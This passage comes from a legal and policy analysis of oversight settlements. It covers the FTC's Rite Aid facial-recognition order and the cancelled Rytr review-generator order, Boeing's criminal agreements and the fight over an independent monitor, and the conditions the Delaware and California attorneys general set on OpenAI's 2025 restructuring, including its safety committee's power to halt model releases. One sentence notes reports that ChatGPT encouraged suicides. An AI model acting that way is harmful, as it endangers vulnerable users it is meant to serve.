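These terms closely match the failures in the complaint. Rite Aid had not asked its first vendor for any test results, and the vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications. The company also did not enforce its image-quality policy. With these failures on record, the FTC could write much more specific terms than the "reasonably designed" security program that the Eleventh Circuit rejected in LabMD, though many of the duties still depend partly on judgment.

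| Duty | What an investigator can check | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year ban | Whether any store or website uses facial recognition | Very little |
| Deletion | Whether the files are gone and vendors have confirmed in writing | Which models "derive" from the pictures |
| Accuracy tests | Whether Rite Aid ran them on time, and the results for each group | How accurate the system has to be |
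| Risk assessment | Whether it exists and covers every required subject | Whether Rite Aid has weighed the risks sensibly |
| Notices | Whether each person on the watchlist, or affected by an alert, got one | Whether a safety concern justified withholding it |
| Complaints | Whether Rite Aid acknowledged each within 7 days and answered within 30 | Whether it investigated properly |
| Shutdown | Whether the system is off | Whether the risk is serious enough to require it |

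The most important judgment is how accurate the system must be. The FTC told businesses that Rite Aid would need "solid proof" of the system's accuracy before deploying it, but neither the agency nor the law firms that analysed the order mention a maximum error rate.

"Accuracy" can also mean different things. Suppose a store has 1,000 visitors a day and the software wrongly flags one in every 1,000. It handles 99.9% of innocent shoppers correctly but produces seven false alerts a week. If it also correctly flags one person on the watchlist that week, only one alert in eight is right. Rite Aid could truthfully cite the first figure as proof of accuracy, while a customer wrongly ordered out of the store would care more about the second. An order could resolve the ambiguity by naming the measure and setting a limit, though the limit might soon look too lenient as the technology improved.

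The shutdown duty raises a similar problem, and the FTC has described it in two ways. In its guidance to businesses, the FTC says Rite Aid must shut the system down if the company has reason to believe that inaccuracies contribute to a risk of harm. Every face-matching system makes some errors, so a literal reading would prohibit almost any use. In its settlement announcement, the FTC says Rite Aid must shut the system down if it cannot control the risks. DLA Piper (2024) similarly describes a duty to decommission the system if Rite Aid cannot effectively mitigate the risks it finds. This version is more workable but lets the company judge its own safeguards first.

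The order requires an outside assessment of Rite Aid's data security every two years, but not of its biometric program, as Perkins Coie pointed out. Rite Aid evaluates that program itself each year and sends the results to its board or senior officers, and its chief executive certifies compliance with the whole order annually. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya warned that companies in future cases should be ready to accept an independent assessor. The notices and complaints partly make up for the lack of one, because a wrongly accused customer knows about an error that an assessor might miss.

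Nobody is likely to see how well the program works, because Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, after a second bankruptcy and more than three years before the ban would have ended.

### The case against Rytr

Rytr offered more than 40 writing tools for tasks from essays to song lyrics, including one called "Testimonial & Review". A subscriber could type in just a product's name and get a detailed review with specific claims that had nothing to do with the input. According to the FTC, one subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services. Another produced 39,200 in one month for "replica" designer handbags and watches.

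The FTC published its complaint and a proposed settlement in September 2024. It alleged that Rytr gave subscribers the means to deceive consumers, and that offering the tool was unfair because it was likely to cause substantial harm and had little or no legitimate use. The settlement banned Rytr from providing any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews or testimonials. The rest of Rytr's tools were unaffected, as Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum* noted.

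According to Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026), Rytr was one of five companies in an enforcement sweep called Operation AI Comply, and its case was the only one that split the commissioners three to two along party lines. Commissioner Ferguson objected that the tool had lawful uses, such as drafting honest reviews, and thought the majority's theory would apply equally to makers of pencils, printers and word processors (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2024). Commissioner Holyoak argued that the agency should not use settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject, and noted that the complaint did not allege that anyone had posted a review written by the tool (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024).

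Public comments divided along similar lines. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, adopted Ferguson's argument. Consumer Reports (2024) wanted the order approved because the most likely use of the tool was to mass-produce misleading reviews. Truth in Advertising (2024) stressed that subscribers did not have to enter anything about their own experience of a product, which is a good answer to the comparison with pencils because a pencil does not make up details. The same majority approved the final order on December 16, 2024, a month before the change of administration.

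### The withdrawal

In July 2025 the White House published the Trump administration's AI policy, America's AI Action Plan. The plan called for a review of the FTC's investigations under the previous administration. It also directed the agency to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

The FTC cancelled Rytr's order on December 22, 2025. Ferguson, by then chairman, and Mark Meador, the only other commissioner, voted 2–0. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* relies on the agency's power to reopen an order in the public interest. The commissioners concluded that the original complaint had never described a violation, and did not claim that the facts or the law had changed since 2024.

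A supplier can be liable for giving others the means to deceive, and the commissioners considered three ways this can happen. The first is giving sellers deceptive marketing material, but the complaint alleged only that Rytr's customers might have used the tool to create some. The second is supplying an inherently deceptive product, but Rytr's tool could also produce an editable first draft of a genuine review. The third is supplying a customer when the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will break the law. The complaint came closest to establishing this third ground, because Rytr's records showed some users generating thousands of reviews, but it did not allege that Rytr knew of any unlawful use or that anyone had published the reviews.

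In their view, the unfairness charge failed because the complaint showed no likely injury and offered no evidence that the tool lacked benefits. They reasoned that the order protected nobody because it corrected no violation, and that it therefore burdened innovation without justification.

The argument about injury is strong, because a fake review that stays in a subscriber's drafts misleads no one. The FTC should have looked for published copies before it brought the case. The argument about Rytr's knowledge is weaker. It is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to need 83,000 reviews of moving companies, and a court might have found that Rytr had reason to know the reviews were fake. The comparison with general-purpose tools is also weak, because the order banned only services dedicated to or marketed for writing reviews.

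The commissioners criticised the 2024 complaint for lacking empirical evidence but gave none themselves about the burden on innovation. They did not estimate what the ban had cost Rytr or identify another developer it had discouraged. They inferred the burden from their view that Rytr had broken no law.

That reasoning could undermine many other settlements, since the FTC seldom proves a case it settles. If a later majority can cancel an order because the complaint now looks weak, the duty lasts only while most commissioners accept its legal basis. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* warned that settled cases were becoming less reliable as precedents, and counted more reopened orders in 2025 than in any earlier year. The commissioners' best reply is that a duty with no legal basis should not survive just because a company once agreed to it, perhaps to avoid the cost of a trial.

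The FTC can also loosen an order much more easily than it can tighten one. Meta has held off the FTC's proposed changes to its order for more than three years. Rytr consented to the cancellation of its order and waived its procedural rights, so the FTC could announce and complete the cancellation on the same day. The agency had taken public comments before approving the order, but the consumer groups that supported it had no similar chance to defend it against cancellation and probably could not appeal.

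### Orders after Rytr

According to Mintz, Rytr's order was the first that the FTC changed under the AI Action Plan, and it may still be the only one. The agency could lift another in response to a pending petition from X, which complains that its order diverts engineers from AI work.

The dismissal of the Rytr settlement will probably have a modest effect on fake reviews, because a 2024 FTC rule still prohibits them. The agency sent companies a letter about that rule, and Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes a shift in the agency's focus from the technology to the people who publish the reviews. That approach targets the deception itself, but it requires the FTC to pursue many sellers instead of one toolmaker.

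The FTC also continues to bring cases against companies that lie about their own AI. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. It had accused them of falsely claiming to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening".

The reasoning in the Rytr decision would be harder to use against the Rite Aid order, because the Rite Aid complaint described people whom employees had searched, expelled or reported to the police. It would be easier to use against an order that relied on unfairness to make an AI developer test for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, since a later commission could again object that the complaint showed no likely injury. An order based on the developer's broken promise to run the tests would be safer, because the FTC would not have to show that an untested model had injured anyone.

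## Boeing's criminal settlements and the dispute over an independent monitor

The FTC's orders are civil, but the Justice Department can make similar bargains with companies it accuses of crimes. It did so with the aircraft maker Boeing in 2021, after two 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. Boeing agreed to run a program to prevent fraud, and in 2024 the department decided that Boeing had failed to do so. Prosecutors then proposed an independent monitor, an outsider who would watch Boeing's compliance continuously. A federal judge rejected their terms, and Boeing ended up with a consultant it chose itself instead of a monitor.

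### What a judge can do

In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors file a criminal charge and put the case on hold while the company meets agreed conditions. If the company complies until the agreement expires, they ask the court to dismiss the charge. In a non-prosecution agreement (NPA), prosecutors promise not to pursue the company in return for similar commitments. If they sign an NPA before filing any charge, no judge has to approve it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, considers an NPA the best result a corporate target can get unless prosecutors drop the matter.

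A judge cannot punish a breach of a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) as contempt or change its terms, as a judge can with a consent decree. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, treated agreements not to prosecute as contracts and noted an earlier ruling that trial judges may not review the substance of a DPA. Boeing's DPA required the judge's approval at the start to suspend the speedy-trial deadline. After that, the Justice Department alone decided whether Boeing was complying. If it found a breach, its remedy was to resume the prosecution.

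Judges have more say when a case ends. Prosecutors need the court's permission to dismiss a charge, and a judge can reject a plea agreement that seems too lenient. But judges have broad discretion to reject a plea agreement and very little to refuse a dismissal, and this difference largely decided how Boeing's case ended.

### The crashes and the 2021 agreement

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. The Deccan Herald explained that both planes had a flight-control system, MCAS, that could push the nose down. The Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with changes Boeing had made to the system.

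Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by interfering with the work of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation safety regulator, but not with causing the deaths. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training 737 MAX pilots needed, so the group relied on incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS. An AI developer that lied to a government testing body about a model could conceivably face the same charge.

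The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) ran for three years from January 7, 2021. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to airlines for the grounding of their planes, $500 million to the victims' families, and a penalty of $243.6 million. Boeing could count what it had already paid the airlines toward their share. The penalty equalled what Boeing had saved, by its own cost estimate, by avoiding full simulator training for pilots. Sentencing guidelines allowed a fine of one to two times that saving, and the department chose the minimum.

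Boeing also had to maintain a compliance program that satisfied a list of minimum requirements, meet with prosecutors and report its progress to them, and promptly disclose any evidence that its employees had defrauded a regulator or an airline.

The Justice Department decided that Boeing did not need a monitor. It reasoned that the misconduct was not widespread, that senior managers had not facilitated it, and that other employees had told different FAA officials about MCAS's expanded role. It also credited Boeing with improvements such as a new safety committee on the board. But the agreement also lists facts that supported imposing a monitor. Boeing's response had frustrated the investigation for six months, and the company had a 1989 criminal conviction, a 2006 non-prosecution agreement, and a 2015 settlement with the FAA over safety and quality.

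The families learned of the deal too late to influence it. When a representative of some of them contacted the department in February 2020, officials replied that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. They later apologised for what they called an internal miscommunication. In October 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas ruled that the relatives were crime victims. The Crime Victims' Rights Act therefore required prosecutors to confer with them before signing. But in February 2023 he held that he could not review or change the agreement. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge as premature in December 2023 because they could still be heard if prosecutors later sought a plea or a dismissal.

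### The finding of breach

On January 5, 2024, two days before Boeing's deferred prosecution agreement was due to expire, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

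The breach concerned Boeing's anti-fraud program, not the door plug. Some of the evidence concerned build records, which workers stamp to certify that they have done a task. False stamps could make Boeing's statements to the FAA about its planes untrue. According to the department's findings, as reproduced by JD Supra, Boeing received hundreds of internal reports of improper stamping and responded with training and messages to staff, but did not test enough to learn whether these worked. The problem persisted, and around April 2024 Boeing told prosecutors that false stamping had occurred in the manufacture of its 787 airliner during the agreement's term.

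A duty to run an adequate compliance program is as vague as the duty in the LabMD order, but under the DPA the vagueness helped the government. Boeing had agreed that the department could decide "in its sole discretion" whether it had complied, so prosecutors did not have to win a dispute between experts over what a good program includes. However, they could not ask a judge to order the missing tests. They could only extend the agreement for up to a year, negotiate again or take the original charge to trial.

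The families' lawyers told Judge O'Connor that the door-plug failure had forced the Justice Department to find a breach. They may be right, since prosecutors had overseen Boeing for three years without announcing one.

### The rejected plea deal

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty. ch-aviation reported that under the agreement Boeing would have paid up to another $243.6 million, spent $455 million on compliance and safety, and accepted a monitor for three years. The monitor would have checked that Boeing's anti-fraud program worked throughout the company.

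Under the plea agreement, the Justice Department would pick six candidates for monitor, Boeing could strike one, and the department would choose among the rest. The monitor would report to the department instead of the court. Boeing would violate its probation if it failed to hire a monitor. But the agreement barred the judge from requiring Boeing, as a condition of probation, to follow the monitor's anti-fraud recommendations, so only the department could press the company to act on them.

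The families wanted the court to choose the monitor and receive the reports, because the Justice Department had already failed to make Boeing comply. The department cited its long experience with monitors and argued that its approach would spare the court's probation office the work. Boeing mainly wanted to limit the monitor to anti-fraud matters and avoid overlap with the FAA's role.

O'Connor rejected the agreement on December 5, 2024, for two reasons (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Order*, 2024). He devoted most of his analysis to a clause requiring the department to choose the monitor "in keeping with the Department's commitment to diversity and inclusion". The government assured him it would choose on merit, but he was not convinced that it would ignore race. He also objected that the agreement sidelined the court even though the government's own attempt to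 secure Boeing's compliance had failed.

Law professors quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Judge Didn't Need to Cite DEI to Reject Boeing Deal, Experts Say* (2024) said O'Connor had gone further than he needed to on race. His point about the court's role was enough to justify the decision. It was also more relevant to whether the monitor would be effective, because it concerned what would happen if Boeing ignored the monitor's advice.

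In defending the clause, the government said that "diversity" included candidates who were not former department officials. Appointing a former official can also threaten independence, because a monitor who is independent of Boeing may still be reluctant to tell former colleagues that their agreement is failing. The department had already told prosecutors, in its 2008 guidance on choosing monitors, to avoid conflicts of interest and instil public confidence. The government said that it had encouraged a wider search for candidates.

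Boeing would have had fairly little influence over the choice of monitor. It could have struck one candidate, a right O'Connor later described as "veto power", but five would have remained and the department would have made the final decision. Facebook has more control over the choice of its assessor.

### The 2025 agreement

Fortune (2025) reported that O'Connor set a trial for June 2025 after months of further negotiations. Prosecutors and Boeing instead signed the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) on May 29.

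| | 2021 DPA | 2024 plea agreement | 2025 NPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conviction | No, if Boeing complied | Yes | No, if Boeing complies |
| New penalty | $243.6 million | Up to $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Outside check | None | Independent monitor | Compliance consultant |
| Who chooses the outsider | – | The department, after Boeing strikes one of six candidates | Boeing |
| Length | Three years | Three years' probation | Two years |
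| Outcome | The department found a breach | The judge rejected it | In force |

The total penalty, including the 2021 payment, came to $487.2 million, the legal maximum. Boeing agreed to pay the families another $444.5 million, about $1.28 million for each person killed, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. Its directors had to offer to meet the families.

At the end of the term, Boeing's chief executive and chief compliance officer must certify that the company has met its compliance obligations. Under the agreement, the certificate counts as a formal statement to the government, so either executive could be prosecuted for knowingly signing a false one.

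The Justice Department said in its *Government Status Report and Consent Motion* (2025) that the agreement would bring money and reforms immediately and avoid the risk of losing at trial. Relatives and lawyers for more than 110 of the dead supported the deal, did not oppose it, or wanted the case resolved without a trial. Lawyers for the families of 47 victims reported their "reluctant approval". One relative wrote that grief returned every time the case came up in court.

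Other families wanted a trial. They argued that the deal let Boeing buy its way out of a conviction, made it pay too little and left it without independent oversight. They also objected that the department had promised, before O'Connor ruled on dismissal, not to prosecute Boeing, so prosecutors would not pursue the charge even if he refused to dismiss it. Some families asked him to appoint a special prosecutor to get around this.

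The department's fear of an acquittal was hard to believe. In 2021 Boeing had admitted the facts of the conspiracy and agreed not to dispute them if the case resumed. The government pointed out that a jury had acquitted one of Boeing's technical pilots, but O'Connor noted that the pilot had argued he was a scapegoat for failings across the company. That defence would not have helped Boeing. Prosecutors had a better reason to be cautious about the crashes themselves, because they said they lacked evidence that the deception had played a role in them, according to ABC News' *US judge rejects Boeing's plea deal in a conspiracy case*. But they did not need to prove that to convict Boeing of defrauding the FAA.

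### Consultant or monitor

The consultant performs some of a monitor's functions, assessing Boeing's progress, recommending improvements and reporting its findings directly to the department. When O'Connor asked how a consultant chosen by Boeing would stop a culture of fraud, the government answered that the consultant would work "next to Boeing" and make sure the company dealt properly with the FAA's concerns.

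Prosecutors argued that Boeing's program had improved since the plea deal and that the FAA was watching the company more closely. The FAA had placed full-time inspectors at each major Boeing factory, who could carry out audits, investigate complaints and speak freely to employees. These inspectors are probably a better safeguard against a badly fitted part than a monitor of anti-fraud controls would be. But the original crime was deceiving the FAA, which makes the agency poorly placed to be the main check on whether Boeing is deceiving it again.

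Boeing's case shows what self-reporting missed, though it cannot show directly what a monitor would have achieved, because Boeing never had one. Hundreds of employees' reports about stamping had reached Boeing's compliance staff, who failed to test whether their response was working. A monitor with access to those reports and a duty to run tests could well have told prosecutors about the problem before 2024. A monitor who relied on managers' descriptions, as PwC did at Facebook, might have found nothing wrong and recorded that Boeing had trained its staff.

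Facebook's experience suggests that an outside reviewer's usefulness depends only partly on who chooses the reviewer. The assessor Facebook chose under the 2019 order still found gaps, probably because the order set stricter rules for the evidence. Boeing's right to choose its consultant matters more if the consultant can also decide what to test, because Boeing has a reason to prefer someone who will test less.

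Under the NPA, Boeing pays the consultant's fees on top of the $455 million it must invest, but money it spends carrying out the consultant's recommendations counts towards that sum. This is a sensible incentive, because until Boeing reaches $455 million, following the recommendations need not increase its total spending, which gives it little reason to refuse them on grounds of cost.

### The dismissal and the appeal

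O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025, but criticised the agreement behind the dismissal. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), he described the government's claimed risk of losing at trial as "unserious". He wrote that the government had insisted a year earlier that Boeing could not fix its culture without an independent monitor, but now trusted the company to do so with a consultant of its own choosing. He agreed with the objecting families that the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe.

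O'Connor concluded that he had no power to act on that view. Under Fifth Circuit precedent, a judge may refuse a dismissal only if it is "clearly contrary to manifest public interest", and must presume that prosecutors are acting in good faith. A judge's belief that a prosecutor made a poor decision does not overcome that presumption, though evidence that the prosecutor took a bribe or disliked the victim could. O'Connor relied on a case in which the Fifth Circuit had reversed a trial judge for refusing to dismiss serious charges in exchange for a guilty plea to a lesser offence elsewhere. Since prosecutors had given reasons and conferred with the families, he had to grant the motion.

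Boeing (2025) had argued for an equally narrow role for the judge. It said the rule requiring a judge's permission to dismiss a charge exists mainly to protect defendants from prosecutors who might harass them by repeatedly dropping and refiling it. A rule with that purpose does little for victims who object to a dismissal the defendant wants.

O'Connor could reject the plea deal because he would have had to impose the agreed sentence himself. The NPA required no sentence, so he had no comparable power to object when prosecutors dropped the monitor. His 2024 decision therefore contributed to a result he thought worse, though he could not have known that prosecutors under a new administration would stop demanding a monitor. The judge who approved Facebook's settlement was also deferential, but he had to find it fair, adequate and reasonable.

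Some of the families asked the Fifth Circuit to set aside both the 2021 and 2025 agreements and reverse the dismissal. At the hearing in February 2026, Boeing's lawyer replied that more than 60 families had "affirmatively supported" the deal, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A three-judge panel unanimously rejected the challenges on March 31. It held that Boeing's breach had ended the 2021 agreement, so the challenge to it was moot. It also found that prosecutors had conferred adequately with the families about the 2025 agreement, and that the victims' rights law gave the court no jurisdiction to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. As a result, no appeals court has decided whether O'Connor was right about the limits of his power.

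The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, called the ruling "badly flawed", according to AP. In *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), he complained that the same court had called the challenge to the DPA premature in 2023 and too late in 2026. His complaint is strong because the families had shown that prosecutors violated their rights in making the agreement but never got a remedy, and Boeing's own breach helped defeat their claim. The families asked the full court to close what they called a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026). The court refused on May 22, 2026, and its judgment took effect in June.

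Sack (2025), in *Boeing DPA Drama Comes To A Close*, saw the case as evidence that prosecutors' discretion remains strong and that victims' influence is growing. The families won hearings, meetings with prosecutors and a judge's agreement with some of their criticisms, but could not obtain a trial or a monitor.

The appeal clarified how prosecutors can enforce the 2025 agreement. The families had argued that the legal deadline for bringing the fraud charge had passed, so the department could not prosecute Boeing for fraud even if it breached the agreement. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, because the agreement preserves any charge that was still timely when the parties signed it, and the original charge was then pending. If Boeing breaches the agreement, the department can charge it again. As in 2021, the department decides whether to declare a breach. It can also end the agreement early; otherwise,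 the agreement will last until at least May 2027.

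## The attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI's 2025 restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI made about 20 commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, in return for their agreement not to object to its restructuring. OpenAI wanted investors to be able to own ordinary shares in its business, and the attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the change. Neither state had charged OpenAI with anything, whereas prosecutors could bargain with Boeing because they had charged it with a crime. One of OpenAI's commitments confirms that a committee of its nonprofit's board can halt the release of an AI model.

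### Why two states had leverage

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and raised $137 million in cash donations, according to OpenAI (2024). A charity has no shareholders who can sue when its directors neglect its purpose, and members of the public usually can't sue either. State attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf.

Jennings had authority because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits everyone. Jennings therefore represented "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

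California law gives the state's attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The law also covers nonprofits incorporated elsewhere that do business or hold assets in California. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (MOU, 2025) between California Attorney General Bonta's office and OpenAI identifies OpenAI's nonprofit as one of these out-of-state nonprofits.

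Jennings's spokesman said state intervention in a company's structure "does not happen often" and usually concerns nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025). California has a statute on the sale of nonprofit health facilities, but Bonta had to rely on general charity law in OpenAI's case.

OpenAI never tested how far that law reached. In *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers denied that the company had misused charitable assets. But they declined to argue about the scope of Bonta's authority, or about whether California or Delaware law applied, while the company was in "productive cooperation" with both offices. They may have been saving those arguments for a lawsuit. By signing the MOU, OpenAI made it much harder for itself to dispute the scope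 of Bonta's authority.

The attorneys general also benefited from OpenAI's need to move quickly. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that investors had made recent funding conditional on a prompt restructuring. A state lawsuit could have cost the company that money even if the state eventually lost.

OpenAI also had some leverage. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a newsletter article published on the day of the deal, cited a Wall Street Journal report that executives had discussed leaving California. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had told Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Jobs and investment clearly mattered to California, since six of the MOU's nine introductory clauses describe OpenAI's ties to the state and paragraph 1 keeps its headquarters there.

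### From the December 2024 plan to the October 2025 deal

Since 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit had controlled a for-profit arm whose duty to the mission came before any obligation to make money. Investors' profits were capped, and any excess belonged to the nonprofit.

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to end this arrangement. A new public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit, would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

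Jennings had opened a review that October, after news of the plan emerged. She disclosed it in a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. Bonta also investigated but declined to join Musk's suit. His office thought Musk appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for himself, Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

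In April 2025 a coalition of legal scholars, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees urged both attorneys general to block the plan. The coalition argued in *An Open Letter* (Not For Private Gain, 2025) that the states would lose their oversight if the nonprofit lost control. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may balance a public benefit against profit, but they owe the public no duty that an attorney general can enforce.

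On May 5, OpenAI changed the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control, a decision that OpenAI (2025) attributed partly to talks with the two attorneys general. The new plan still removed the profit caps. "Control" now meant choosing the PBC's directors, and Not For Private Gain objected that those directors would still have no overriding duty to the mission unless the PBC's charter imposed one.

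In September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, the attorneys general told OpenAI's board in a letter that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it, MLex reported. The letter was legally important because it treated an unsafe product as a possible breach of charity law, which does not require proof that the company deceived anyone.

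The MOU is dated October 27, 2025. Jennings issued her statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new OpenAI Group PBC, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

### What directors may consider

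Delaware law normally requires a PBC's directors to balance the public benefit, the shareholders' interests and the interests of people the company affects. Paragraph 8 of the MOU makes an exception for "safety and security issues". On these issues, OpenAI Group's charter must require its directors to "consider only the Mission", and not the shareholders' financial interests or any other interest.

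This partly answers the coalition's May objection. If the directors delay a model because they think it is dangerous, shareholders would find it very hard to sue them over the lost revenue. This protection is probably the rule's main practical benefit.

The rule does less to restrain directors who want to move fast, because they can frame a commercial argument in terms of the mission. OpenAI's lawyers did this in their letter to Bonta, arguing that OpenAI's ability to ensure beneficial AGI would suffer if it could not compete with better-funded rivals. A director who believes this could vote to release a risky model without considering the shareholders' interests at all. An attorney general who suspected a financial motive would have to prove it, and board minutes seldom record one.

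### The Safety and Security Committee

Paragraph 9 keeps the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) within the nonprofit. The committee oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI "with respect to model development and deployment". The PBC must also sign a contract with the nonprofit giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions in this area. OpenAI has to send the contract, and any material amendments, to California's attorney general "promptly".

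Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair must be a director of the nonprofit who does not sit on the PBC's board. The first chair under the deal is Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives everything the PBC's directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. The MOU does not bar the committee's other members from sitting on both boards.

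Paragraph 11 confirms that the SSC can require "mitigation measures", including halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets levels of dangerous capability that call for extra safeguards. Paragraph 11 lets the committee rely on its own judgment if, for example, a model scores just below the level for cyberattacks but the committee doubts the quality of the test. Without the paragraph, the PBC's managers could argue that the model had passed and the committee had no grounds to stop it.

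Paragraph 11 gives the committee a power but does not specify when the committee must use it, so a committee that approved every model would not breach the paragraph. The relevant duty is in paragraph 5, which requires the nonprofit's directors to support the mission and to act with loyalty and care. An attorney general could sue them for approving a dangerous model for commercial reasons, but courts generally defer to directors who seem to have acted in good faith.

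Paragraph 11 mentions halting only a "release", although a model can also cause harm during training or internal use. The committee can probably intervene at those stages too, because paragraph 9 covers development and "mitigation measures" is a broad phrase. A clause naming training and internal use would have avoided dispute over whether it can.

### Who controls the directors

The Foundation's control depends on a class of shares called Class N. While the Foundation holds them, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. Under paragraph 7, the PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or create other shares that vote on directors.

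Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warned that shareholders could use this power against directors who put the mission first. The danger looks small for now because, if votes match the stakes at closing, opponents of the Foundation would need about 90% of the shares it does not own, including Microsoft's. The danger will grow if new share issues dilute the Foundation's stake.

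The overlap between the two boards is a more serious weakness. At closing, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. OpenAI's stated reasons include avoiding "fragmented governance". But a director on both boards helps decide whether to remove himself, so the Foundation's power to fire PBC directors is a much weaker threat than it appears.

The MOU deals with the overlap in two modest ways. Paragraph 14 requires that, within a year, a second director besides the committee's chair serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paragraph 21 requires directors on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties. The PBC's chief compliance officer helps give that training, which is an odd choice because the training is about not favouring the PBC.

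Paragraph 15 requires most of the PBC's directors to be independent, but the PBC's board decides who qualifies. Obsolete identified four of the original eight directors as plausibly not independent. Altman is an employee, and the other three ran businesses that were OpenAI's customers or stood to benefit from its growth. A test strict enough to exclude all four would have left the board without an independent majority.

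### Reports, meetings and advance notice

The PBC must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates "progress toward its mission" (paragraph 17). The MOU does not require the report to cover safety incidents or state how often the SSC delayed a model, so a report about medical research and new users might satisfy this requirement.

Paragraph 18 requires senior PBC staff to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee to be available twice a year. OpenAI has to provide "timely information" about its operations before these meetings. The paragraph does not mention the SSC, whose members know most about safety decisions. The attorney general's staff can presumably ask to meet SSC members, but the paragraph does not require them to attend.

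The Foundation must give at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four changes (paragraph 19):

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- a charter amendment that takes away the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially weakens its Class N shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

Paragraph 20 lets the attorney general hire experts to review these changes and charge the reasonable cost to the nonprofit. It also provides that a notice omitting material facts does not start the 21-day period. The clause is well drafted, but it covers only the changes that require 21 days' notice. If California wanted a machine-learning expert to examine how the SSC had handled a risky model, the MOU would not require OpenAI to pay.

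The attorney general cannot veto any of the four changes, and would have to persuade OpenAI to drop one or ask a court to stop it. Three weeks' notice leaves little time to prepare a court case, but it is much better than learning of the change after it happened.

The MOU provides for far less checking than the FTC's orders do. It does not appoint an assessor or monitor to test OpenAI's safety practices. Unlike Facebook's 2019 order, it sets no deadline for reporting incidents, even dangerous failures of OpenAI's models.

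### Enforcing and ending the agreement

Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco (paragraph 24). The MOU sets no penalties, so California would have to either ask a judge to order compliance or use its general powers over charities, which paragraph 28 preserves. A judge could easily order OpenAI to publish a late report or appoint a missing director. An order about a model the SSC should have stopped would be harder to write, particularly once the public was using the model.

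Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given his office accurate and complete information. If the company concealed something important, the state could argue that the promise no longer binds it. But the restructuring is finished, and a court would probably consider reversing it only if the deception were very serious.

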